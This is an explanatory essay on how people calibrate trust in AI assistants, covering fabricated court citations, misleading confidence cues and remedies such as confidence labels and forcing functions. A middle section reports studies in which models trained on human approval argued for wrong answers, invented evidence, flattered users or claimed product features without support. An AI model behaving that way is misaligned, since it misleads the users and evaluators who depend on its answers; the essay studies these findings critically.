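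Researchers classify the same behaviour differently. Casolin and colleagues compare three ways of classifying a person who starts with a wrong answer, gets correct advice and accepts it. In two of them this is appropriate or correct reliance, but in the third it is "beneficial over-reliance". Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten took the traditional view, which counts only whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Ten also took people's first answers into account, and two used the scheme that includes beneficial over-reliance. Attempts to improve reliance had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no explicit effect in six. Some of the variation in these results may come from how reliance was measured rather than from the attempts to improve it.

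### Invented citations in court

The best-documented harm from trusting particular AI answers is in court cases. The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of legal decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that don't exist. His entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in June 2023, records ten fabricated cases.

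Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 court decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. According to the software vendor Vaquill, the list had roughly tripled to 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

The true number of invented citations must be higher. Charlotin, quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, says the list covers only legal decisions, not all fake citations. A citation that nobody checked, or that a lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote about it, would not appear. The growth may have several causes, including wider use of AI and more careful checking by judges and opponents.

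A legal citation has a fixed form, with the names of the parties, a volume, a page and a year. In a human lawyer's document, that form is a fairly good sign that the case exists, because inventing a case takes effort and can end a career. A language model can produce the same form whether or not the case exists, so anyone who accepts its citations because they look right is relying on a much less informative cue.

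Specialised software reduces this problem but does not remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and co-authors, in which legal research systems that look up documents before answering still gave invented or false information 17% to 33% of the time. The rates may have changed since. At 17%, a lawyer who used ten unchecked answers would have an 84% chance of including at least one with such an error, if the errors were independent. Even a lawyer who knew the exact error rate would still need to find out which answers were wrong, and looking up a case is an easy way to do so.

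The list can't show whether lawyers trust AI by the right amount on average, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without any trouble. It also doesn't record why each person failed to check the citations. Some may have believed them, while others may have been short of time or relied on a colleague. The cases are still good evidence that trust in individual answers can do serious harm.

### When a wrong cue does no harm yet

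A bad reason for trust can be harmless as long as it leads to the same decisions as a good one. Suppose someone puts 80% trust in every answer because the assistant's maker is famous, and no available cue can separate right answers from wrong ones. Her squared error is 0.160, the lowest anyone in her position can achieve. A second user who reached 80% by testing the assistant would do no better on the next hundred answers. The user who judged answers by their tone did worse because she trusted some more than others, although they were equally reliable.

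Some decisions depend only on the average. A manager deciding whether to buy an AI assistant for the whole office needs to know how much it will help overall. If he gets that figure right for a bad reason, he still makes the right decision. But the average isn't enough for his employees, who have to decide what to do with each answer.

Low stakes can make a wrong cue harmless too. Someone who picks the wrong film because an answer sounded confident loses little. In the example with a $10 gain, relying on tone did the user no harm when a wrong answer cost only $5, because she acted on every answer anyway. A very high cost can also make relying on tone harmless, because she may then act on no answers at all.

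Finally, a cue may happen to track accuracy. If the assistant's confident answers are 95% right and its hedged ones 50% right, the user who follows tone has an error of 0.115, lower than that of everyone who ignores it. Tone helps her for now, though she may not know why it works and could be misled if it stopped working.

### Miscalibration on purpose

Collins and Juvina (2021), in *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary*, question whether trust should always match trustworthiness. They accept that matching the two is a good general aim, but point to a computational model of trust which predicts that brief mismatches are critical for lasting success in some situations where people depend on each other and can't be sure what the others will do. One example is the trust game, in which one player hands over money, the sum grows, and the other player decides how much to give back. Collins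 and Juvina tested the model's predictions in a version that lets players choose when to interact and with whom.

A little too much trust could help in such a game. After two players have let each other down, each has good evidence against the other, and if both act on it, they will never cooperate again. One of them has to offer more trust than the record supports before the other can show that he has changed.

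This part of the argument does not apply to a chatbot, because its answers about tax don't become more accurate when a user takes a chance on it. But there is a related reason to depart from calibration. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes a trap in which people need new evidence to correct their trust, but can't get it without first changing their behaviour. Someone who gave up on an assistant two years ago will not learn that it has improved unless she uses it again. Trying it on a few questions whose answers she can check may take her some time, but it may save her much more.

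Whether this counts as miscalibrated trust depends on the definition. If trust is an estimate of reliability, hers can be as accurate as her evidence allows, because she can expect the assistant to fail and still try it in order to learn. If trust is a willingness to depend on the system, she trusts it more than its record supports. Either way, she chooses the occasion, limits the risk and finds out whether she was right, while a user who follows the assistant because it sounds confident does none of these things.

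## What happens when a cue stops going with reliability?

A cue can track accuracy for months and then stop. Suppose an assistant gives 300 answers. It words 200 confidently, and 90% of those are right. It hedges the other 100, and 60% of those are right. Its user puts 90% trust in the confident answers and 60% in the hedged ones, so her trust matches the assistant's accuracy at both levels and on average. Her mean squared error is 0.140, lower than the 0.160 of someone who puts 80% trust in every answer.

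The developer then releases an update that makes every answer sound confident but leaves overall accuracy at 80%. The user now puts 90% trust in all 300 answers, including the 100 that the old version would have hedged, which are still right only 60% of the time, so her error rises to 0.170.

If she gains $10 by acting on a right answer and loses $50 by acting on a wrong one, she should act only when her trust is above 83%.

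| | Answers she acts on | Her result | Result with 80% trust in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 200 confident ones | +$800 | $0 |
| After the update | All 300 | −$600 | $0 |

The update makes her $1,400 worse off, although the assistant is as accurate as before. She loses $800 because a useful cue has disappeared, and she could recover that money only by finding another cue. She loses the other $600 because she still trusts the tone.

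Before the update, no comparison of her trust with the assistant's accuracy would have shown an error. An experiment that changed the assistant's tone but not its answers, like the one by Steyvers and colleagues, could have shown that her trust depended on tone.

She may not discover the problem quickly. If she checks 20 of the new answers, she will expect 2 errors and typically find 4, but an assistant that was right 90% of the time would also make 4 or more errors in 13% of such samples. She would need to check about 70 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The missing hedges are much easier to notice, since the old version would have given 20 confident answers in a row only about once in 3,300 tries. But she may take their absence as good news, because an assistant that had really improved to 90% on everything would also stop hedging.

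### When reliability shifts

People respond to changes in a system's reliability, but not always in the way this user needs. Wischnewski and colleagues report that users reacted rather slowly in the experiment where falls in reliability affected their ratings more than rises did. Lu and Sarter found that people trusted a system more after it recovered from a small, short drop in reliability than after a large, short one. Holländer and co-authors found that when one part of a system failed, people lost trust in the whole system.

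The user in the example needs to lower her trust in a third of the answers and keep it the same for the rest. A general loss of trust would stop her acting on the bad answers, but also on the good ones. The survey includes one study closer to her situation, in which unreliable displays of a system's uncertainty led people to over-trust the system.

Users can also react too little to an AI's errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram. The mean bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

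In this game, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth up to 45 cents, and one that succeeds half the time is worth up to 25. Bids fell by only 6 cents, though the value fell by 20. This comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their skill or disliked the gamble. It suggests that people can notice errors but still adjust too little.

### From one task to another

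A cue can also fail without any update, when a user asks the assistant a new kind of question. Her evidence for trusting the cue comes from tasks that may have little to do with the new one, so she has to guess how well it applies.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses about questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Each participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. When they did, their revisions followed patterns regular enough for a small language model to predict fairly well. This model also predicted that people would revise more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

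Vafa and colleagues then compared the predicted expectations with what eight language models could do. On their scale from 0 to 1, a model scores higher when expectations are high where it is right and low where it is wrong. The more confidence a user requires before relying on a model, the more heavily the score weights the model's wrong answers.

| Confidence the user requires | GPT-4 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
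|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, matched people's expectations best when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered most. When people saw it succeed, they expected it to succeed on questions it got wrong. But the differences in the last row are small, and all eight models are now old. Participants also judged an unnamed model from a single answer, while real users see many.

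The reasoning behind the result doesn't depend on those models. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who understands the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic and get only right answers. If she sees the second model solve an advanced problem, she may trust it with all three subjects. If she asks it the same number of questions in each, a third of its answers will be wrong, so she gets a higher error rate from the more capable model.

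People seem to make this mistake because they judge AI as they would a person. Someone who can do advanced calculus can almost certainly do basic calculus, because she had to learn it first. A language model's abilities don't have to build on one another like this. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices in decision problems were much closer to the average human choice than to what GPT-4o actually chose.

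The diagram experiment complicates this account. Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, because they are more surprising and make people less certain how the tool will perform. The mean bids were 23 and 25 cents, and the difference was not statistically significant. The errors followed a simple pattern, though, falling on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an unfamiliar pattern of strengths if they can see it clearly.

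Chatbots rarely fail in such an orderly way. Vafa and colleagues describe how Llama-2 correctly tracked the positions of players in a football match and then failed on an almost identical problem. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that, for reasons like these, repeated use and feedback do not fully correct people's misperceptions of what AI can do.

### Training on approval

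Developers can unintentionally weaken a cue when they train a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second model (the "reward model") learns to predict their ratings, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer confident answers, training will reward confidence whether or not the answers are right. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites research in which raters favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

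The best-known experiment on this problem is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly. Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved of their output more often, including when it was wrong.

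| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories; judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41% | 65% |
| Stories; general preference votes | 9.4 points | 47% | 70% |
| Programs; two simple tests | 14.3 points | 30% | 48% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

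*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) identifies serious faults in this experiment. The code had cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model was never given the stories, so it could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used preference votes, with the full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

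Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two versions. The cuts affected only about a third of the programming problems, and they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of that result. In a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen and co-authors defend the set-up as realistic, saying that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and that human raters often have no time to read them.

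Given this criticism, the experiment is evidence about training in which neither the model nor the rater has the facts. People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, but in the story task, sounding right was almost the only way for a model to earn a higher score. In the rerun, where the model and the rater both had the facts, training made the model more accurate. Other researchers don't always make this distinction, and *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) still cites the original paper among its evidence that training on feedback can lead to manipulation.

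A later experiment, in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025), closely resembles the update at the start of this section. It used small Llama models that had learned to maximise shoppers' immediate satisfaction. A shopper wanted a product with a certain feature, and the assistant's information confirmed that the product had it, ruled it out, or didn't mention it. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8b.

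| The assistant's information | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the information was missing, the share of answers that admitted uncertainty fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. Before training, the assistant had evidence for 73% of its positive claims. Afterwards it had evidence for 39%. Because the three cases were equally common, it would have had evidence for 33% if it had simply claimed every feature every time. A shopper who had learned to trust a "yes" from the old version would have been trusting mostly unsupported claims from the new one.

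Liang and colleagues estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and concluded that after the training it had mostly stopped reporting what it could still work out. The experiment is limited because the models were small, a language model classified their claims, and nobody measured shoppers' trust. Products trained on several goals at once may behave better.

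According to *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), models trained to follow instructions were up to 70% less deceptive than models without that training in cooperative tasks, such as giving nutrition advice, but often more deceptive in bargaining and other strategic tasks. Human feedback can therefore strengthen or weaken the link between a model's claims and the truth, depending partly on whether honesty helps the model succeed at the task.

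### Votes for style

The preference votes in Wen and colleagues' experiment came from Chatbot Arena, where people enter a prompt, compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes. Wen and colleagues point out that companies use these ratings to evaluate, train and advertise their models, although the voters are often untrained, anonymous and quick to decide. They also cite a study in which a model trained on votes from a question-and-answer site produced longer answers of lower quality.

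Even a weak preference for style can change a ranking. Imagine 100 votes between two equally accurate models, one of which writes longer and better-formatted answers. In 30 of the votes, voters can tell which answer is better, and each model wins 15. In the other 70, voters can't tell, and they choose the more stylish model 60% of the time. That model wins 57 votes to 43, a lead of about 49 points on the Elo rating scale. It would still win 52 to 48 if its rival had given the better answer in 20 of the first 30 votes.

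These figures are invented, and the experiment by Wen and colleagues does not measure how much style affects real votes. In the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, a reward model trained on the same kind of votes led to higher accuracy, which suggests that the votes also contain information about quality. A user who chooses a model by its place in such a ranking can't tell how much of its lead comes from better answers.

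### Faking the signs

Sellers can also make a cue misleading on purpose, for instance by giving an unreliable system a human-like manner, as Wischnewski and colleagues warn. Unlike an accidental change, deliberate imitation responds to what buyers do, because the more they rely on a cue, the more the seller of an unreliable system gains by copying it.

In the example of polished interfaces, 80 of 100 polished products and 40 of 100 plain ones were good. Suppose buyers learn to prefer polish, and the makers of 45 of the 60 bad plain products then pay for a better design. Now only 80 of the 145 polished products are good, or 55%, compared with 40 of the 55 plain ones, or 73%. Buyers who still prefer polish would do better by choosing at random. If the makers of all the remaining plain products, including the good ones, also paid for a better design, all 200 products would look polished and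 the cue would carry no information.

Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that someone with bad intentions could misuse their method, which predicts which answers change people's expectations. A dishonest seller could use it to choose demonstrations that make a model seem more capable than it is, even if every answer in them was genuine.

Tools for catching deliberate deception may not catch accidental deception. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that examines a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at identifying faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. But it did little better than guessing on faulty programs from Wen and colleagues' own model, which nobody had meant to make misleading.

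### Every cue can fail

One could defend the user who relied on tone by arguing that all evidence of reliability is indirect. If she had tested the assistant instead, her results would also have described the old version. Even a perfect record covers only past answers, and a user must assume that the next ones will be similar. If a cue is a bad reason for trust because it might stop working, then so is every other reason for trust.

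This reply is right about the user's choice before the update. Tone was informative then, and she earned $800 by following it and would have earned nothing by ignoring it. She would have been foolish to ignore it just because it might one day stop being informative.

How much risk she should accept depends on the stakes. She gains $800 on every 300 answers while the link holds and loses $600 on every 300 after it breaks, so following tone is better than ignoring it if the link holds for more than 43% of the answers. If a wrong answer cost $80 instead of $50, she would gain only $200 while the link held and lose $2,400 afterwards. The link would then have to hold for more than 92% of the answers.

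So even given this reply, some cues are better than others, because they differ in how easily they stop going with reliability and in how soon a user would find out.

### Sturdier cues

A sign of reliability that is hard to fake can still go out of date. Also, even if a bad model could not earn a certificate for answers about tax, a buyer could not use that certificate to judge a model's answers about medicine.

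A cue that comes directly from the process that produces the answer is more likely to change when that process changes. In the shopping experiment, the model's internal probabilities seem to have stayed informative after its claims became unreliable. A confidence figure computed from those probabilities might therefore have stayed useful after training made the wording a poor cue. The figure could still mislead users if developers adjusted it to please them, or if the model's probabilities were wrong for a particular kind of question, as they were for most models when Lee asked them to match handwritten answers to people of different ages.

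Regular checks can reveal that a cue no longer goes with reliability, whatever the cause, provided they test the cue as well as the system. A developer who measured only overall accuracy would find 80% before and after the update and report no change. Measuring the accuracy of confident answers separately would show that it had fallen from 90% to 80%. A user who can't check enough answers to do this can still watch for changes in the cue. If an assistant that used to hedge a third of its answers suddenly stops, she knows that what she learned about its tone may no longer apply, though she can't tell from this change alone whether the assistant has become better or worse.

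## What helps users to trust for the right reasons?

Few people will test an assistant's tone after every update, so researchers have looked for ways to help them. Some make the cues more accurate, some give users evidence of how well a system performs, and others get users to check more or make checking easier.

A remedy works if it makes users' trust match the AI's reliability more closely, and lowering trust is not enough to do that. A warning that made people reject more answers of every kind would look successful in a study that counted only the wrong answers they accepted, even though they would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

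### Making the cue accurate

If an assistant sounded sure only when it was likely to be right, users could safely go by its tone. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested how much accurate confidence labels could help. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants chose an answer, saw advice from a simulated AI system that was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could then change their answer.

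The AI's advice was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. The confidence label fitted the advice on 8 puzzles, showing high confidence when the answer was right or low confidence when it was wrong. The label was misleading on 7 puzzles and moderate on the other 5. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points where the label fitted, but by only 2 where it was misleading. When the AI was right and participants had been wrong, most corrected their answer if the label showed high confidence, but most stayed wrong if it showed only slight confidence.

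The researchers scripted the confidence labels, so the experiment shows what accurate labels could achieve, not whether a real model can provide them. A model's confidence can be informative about trivia and misleading about other questions. A low-confidence label also can't give users the right answer. People in a pilot study solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone, so many who rightly rejected bad advice would still have got the puzzle wrong.

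An accurate cue can take almost any form. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a driving simulator that helped people adjust their trust by releasing a lemon scent when the automated car became less reliable and a lavender scent when it became more reliable. These scents have no natural connection with reliability, but trust based on them is warranted as long as the car's actual reliability determines which scent is released. Similarly, a developer could choose any phrase to mean "60% sure", provided that answers with that phrase were right 60% of the time and the developer rechecked this after each update.

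Developers can also limit persuasive features, such as explanations, to answers that are likely to be right. Explanations tend to make people rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, so Bansal and co-authors tried showing them only when the AI was fairly confident. Mehrotra and colleagues report that this helped people calibrate their trust. The method depends on the AI's confidence being accurate, because an explanation for a confident mistake would make the mistake more convincing.

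### When users trust the remedy too much

Across the puzzle experiment, the confidence labels were nearly useless, since they fitted the advice 8 times and were misleading 7 times, but participants followed them anyway. Wischnewski and colleagues describe this difficulty as a second layer of trust. Information that helps people decide whether to trust a system is itself something new to trust, and people may trust it because it looks official or precise.

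Their main example is Yeh and Wickens's 2001 experiment, in which participants trusted unreliable displays of uncertainty too much. They also cite Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors, who found that people were worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes when they could see more of how it worked, perhaps because they had too much to take in.

The absence of a warning can cause a similar problem if users take it as approval. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a user checks 50 at random. She will typically find 10 errors. The developer then adds a warning to 20 answers, of which 8 are wrong. The warnings are informative, because 40% of the marked answers are wrong compared with 15% of the others. But if she trusts the unmarked answers and checks only the marked ones, she will find 8 errors instead of 10. She makes 30 fewer checks, but she might not accept that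 trade-off if she knew about it.

Developers have to test a warning or a confidence score as carefully as the system it describes. They also have to test it on people, because its effect depends on what users stop doing once they have it. Users may discover for themselves that a score is misleading, but only if they check enough answers.

### Telling users what the system can do

A developer can also tell users how accurate a system is on each kind of task and where it fails. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Khastgir and co-authors, who explained an automated vehicle's capabilities and limitations before people used it. Trust rose for both the more capable and the less capable vehicle, but accidents with the less capable one fell, a benefit the study would have missed if it had measured only trust. People may have felt more comfortable with the less capable vehicle because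 they knew when not to depend on it.

Stating limitations had much less effect in an experiment on skin cancer. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the United Kingdom an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment came with scores for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma and how reliable the assessment was, and a map of the areas that influenced it. Participants rated how much they trusted each assessment and estimated its accuracy.

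Before they began, participants received one of five introductions. The first group saw no examples, the second saw confident assessments, the third saw unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the result, even though the lesion was the same.

This disclosure made no significant difference to calibration on a 30-item questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole. It had some inconsistent effects on the case-by-case ratings. Ventura and colleagues compared these ratings with six measures of the system's performance. The group that learned about the limitation differed significantly from the group with no examples in three of the six comparisons for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. It rarely differed from the groups that had seen examples.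 Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Participants saw one of five sets of cases, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust was calibrated, while the introductions explained about 3% more. Part of this gap comes from how calibration was measured. It was the distance between a participant's trust and the system's performance, and the system's performance differed between sets. Someone who put 70% trust in every assessment would therefore look well calibrated with one set and poorly calibrated with another. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in trust itself.

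Participants did not become steadily better calibrated over the 15 cases either. They never found out which assessments were correct, so we can infer little from this result about experience with feedback.

### Practice with feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared experience with and without feedback. In their first experiment, 123 students answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. After each conversation, students gave a final answer and learned whether it was right.

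On the first four questions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student and was right about half the time, regardless of its record on the first four. The table shows how often students adopted the model's answer when it disagreed with them.

| Model's record on the first four questions | First question | Fourth question | Fifth question |
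|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% |

Students learned from the feedback and rated the model as often incorrect, but it still persuaded 61% of them after giving four wrong answers out of four. By chance alone, about 40% would have switched. Students gave in more often on the fifth question than on the fourth, probably because they had felt very unsure about the fifth.

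Without feedback, students did not learn at all. In the paper's summary of its four experiments, when people received feedback, a consistently right model persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%. These rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table, partly because the later experiments ended with a question that participants felt confident about.

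The instructions in the first experiment included a disclaimer, like the one under many chatbots, that the advisor might not always be correct and that students should think critically. The second experiment used the same procedure without feedback, and a model with a good record was no more persuasive than one with a bad record, so a general disclaimer did not replace feedback. However, *PaperTrail* (2026) cites research in which a simple disclaimer that stayed on the screen could be effective.

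These rates may overstate how easily people give in to an ordinary assistant, which isn't trying to win an argument. Feedback doesn't always help. Wischnewski and colleagues report that it improved calibration in several experiments, but Lu and Sarter found no effect from telling people about their own performance or the system's. Feedback is most likely to help when people practice on questions like their own, because what they learn from trivia may not apply to tax questions.

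### Making people think first

Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt the habit of accepting an answer immediately. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" makes people stop and reconsider.

Buçinca and co-authors tested three forcing functions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. With the forcing functions, people had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The table combines the three, which did not differ significantly from one another.

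| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions, which make people think, reduced over-reliance, but people using them still did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. Forcing functions also didn't significantly improve overall performance. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the published averages imply that when it was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67% with a forcing function. Per 100 meals, people with a forcing function would get about 5 more right where the AI was wrong and about 4 fewer where it was right. This estimate is rough because the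 averages are rounded and adjusted. It suggests that people became somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, but also more reluctant to take any advice.

That tradeoff may be worthwhile if following bad advice does more harm than ignoring good advice. But forcing functions don't always reduce reliance on bad advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research in which forcing functions increased over-reliance.

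Research on language models has produced similar results. *PaperTrail* summarises one study in which marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer reduced over-reliance, but often slowed people down and did not reliably make their reliance more appropriate. *AI Watchdog* says its authors knew of no test of forcing functions as a defence against manipulation in longer conversations with AI.

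### The cost of checking

Most of these remedies take time and effort. Waiting 30 seconds before each of 100 answers, for example, adds 50 minutes. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in *Communications of the ACM*, quotes a researcher, Riva, who thinks professionals in fields such as medicine and law may accept this kind of friction. He expects consumers to abandon a system that demands more thought, even if it would improve their decisions. The article also reports that Buçinca's participants disliked the forcing functions. People already inclined to reason carefully benefited most, so this kind of remedy may be least effective for the users who most need it.

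Making answers easier to check avoids some of this resistance. *AI Watchdog* reports that in the five studies by Vasconcelos and co-authors, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. This makes sense if people weigh the time and effort each option takes. Suppose an assistant is wrong 20% of the time and acting on a wrong answer wastes 30 minutes. Accepting an answer unchecked then wastes 6 minutes on average. Accepting it is sensible if the user would need 8 minutes to check the answer or 10 to do the task herself.

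If the assistant links to the exact passage that supports its answer, checking time falls to 2 minutes. Checking every answer and redoing the wrong ones then takes an average of 4 minutes, so it becomes the better choice, without anyone having to warn her or change her opinion of the assistant. The link helps only if the passage settles the question, and many questions, such as whether to accept a job, have no such passage.

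### Prompts that appear only when needed

*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that monitoring constant displays can also increase people's workload. This is one reason researchers now study systems that decide when to show information. Okamura and Yamada tested an early version in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*. Participants flew a simulated drone and looked for potholes, either checking each image themselves or leaving it to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, but only 50% in a storm. Participants had learned that people were right about 75% of the time.

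An indicator on the screen always showed the drone's reliability. In four of the five groups, participants who kept choosing automatic inspection during the storm also got a prompt. The table shows how often each group checked images manually during the storm and how accurate their inspections were.

| Prompt | Manual checks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 37% | 62% |
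| Falling tone | 42% | 65% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 63% | 72% |

The group without prompts hardly changed its behaviour when the storm began, although participants could see the indicator fall and hear the thunder. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", was the only prompt that led to significantly more manual checking than no prompt. It also helped people distinguish images with potholes from those without, though the differences in overall accuracy weren't significant. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the message worked because it mentioned the choice people were making, while the other prompts were only general cautions.

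The results come from the 116 of 194 participants who inspected enough locations in time, and the experiment tested only over-trust. This kind of prompt would be much harder to use in a chatbot, because it requires knowing how likely the chatbot's answer is to be wrong and how well the user would do without it. The drone's designers had set its error rate and could estimate how well users would do without it.

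*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tried a related method with a language model. When a user's trust was low, the assistant gave an argument for its answer. When trust was high, it gave an argument for another answer if it had generated one. Under-reliance fell from 65.1% to 44.4% among users with low trust, and over-reliance fell from 56.4% to 42.4% among users with high trust.

These changes are large in both directions. But the assistant chose each argument by how much the user trusted it, not by whether its answer was right, so a user with low trust would get a supporting argument even for a wrong answer. Users who rejected fewer right answers may also have accepted more wrong ones, so we can't conclude from the two figures that they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

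### Who should carry the burden?

Researchers disagree about how much users should do to calibrate their own trust. Wischnewski and colleagues observe that most remedies give everyone the same information and expect them to adjust. If trust is still wrong afterwards, the failure looks like the user's. They want developers to take on more of the burden by building systems that adapt to each user, which would make the failure the system's. Ventura and colleagues, however, conclude that calibrating trust requires substantial involvement from users.

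Often only the user knows what is at stake. A developer can't tell whether someone who asks about a drug dose is writing a novel or treating a child. Courts have also held lawyers responsible for filing citations that AI invented, since a lawyer can look up a case before relying on it.

Users can't easily measure an AI assistant's reliability. If a million people each spend 10 minutes checking 20 of its answers, they will spend about 167,000 hours in total, and each will still have only a rough idea of its accuracy. The developer can get a much more precise figure by checking 1,000 answers, which takes about 167 hours even at 10 minutes per answer. The developer also knows when the model has changed.

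Developers have a financial reason to correct under-trust but much less reason to correct over-trust. Mehrotra and colleagues found that most of the industry guidelines they reviewed aimed to build users' trust, and only one, Google's PAIR guidebook, gave advice on calibrating it. The guidebook recommends telling users what a system can't do, and considering what happens if they trust a false alarm or a false reassurance. Researchers can have the same bias. Wischnewski and colleagues excluded some health studies from their survey for trying to increase trust regardless of what the system could do.

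An outside assessor has less reason to overstate a product's reliability, provided the developer doesn't control the assessor's income. But an assessor can only test kinds of question, so someone still has to decide whether to act on a particular answer. The most defensible arrangement is for developers to measure reliability, outsiders to check the measurements, and users to judge the stakes. Users then have a much easier task than working out a system's reliability from its tone.

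### May an irrelevant cue correct under-trust?

If people trust a good system too little, a friendlier manner or a better-known name might raise their trust to the right level. Wischnewski and colleagues ask whether using such cues is acceptable and decline to answer. They point out that designers can't always avoid them, because people will respond to a robot's body and a company's name even when designers don't intend it.

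The case for friendlier design is clearest when users lose out by trusting too little. Suppose a user gains $10 when she acts on a right answer and loses $20 when she acts on a wrong one, so she acts only if her trust is above 67%. The assistant is right 80% of the time, but she trusts it at 60% and ignores it. If a friendlier design raises her trust to 80%, she gains $400 over 100 answers instead of nothing. Mehrotra and colleagues list human-likeness as one way to achieve appropriate trust, citing an experiment in which people's compliance matched an aid's reliability better as the aid became more human-like.

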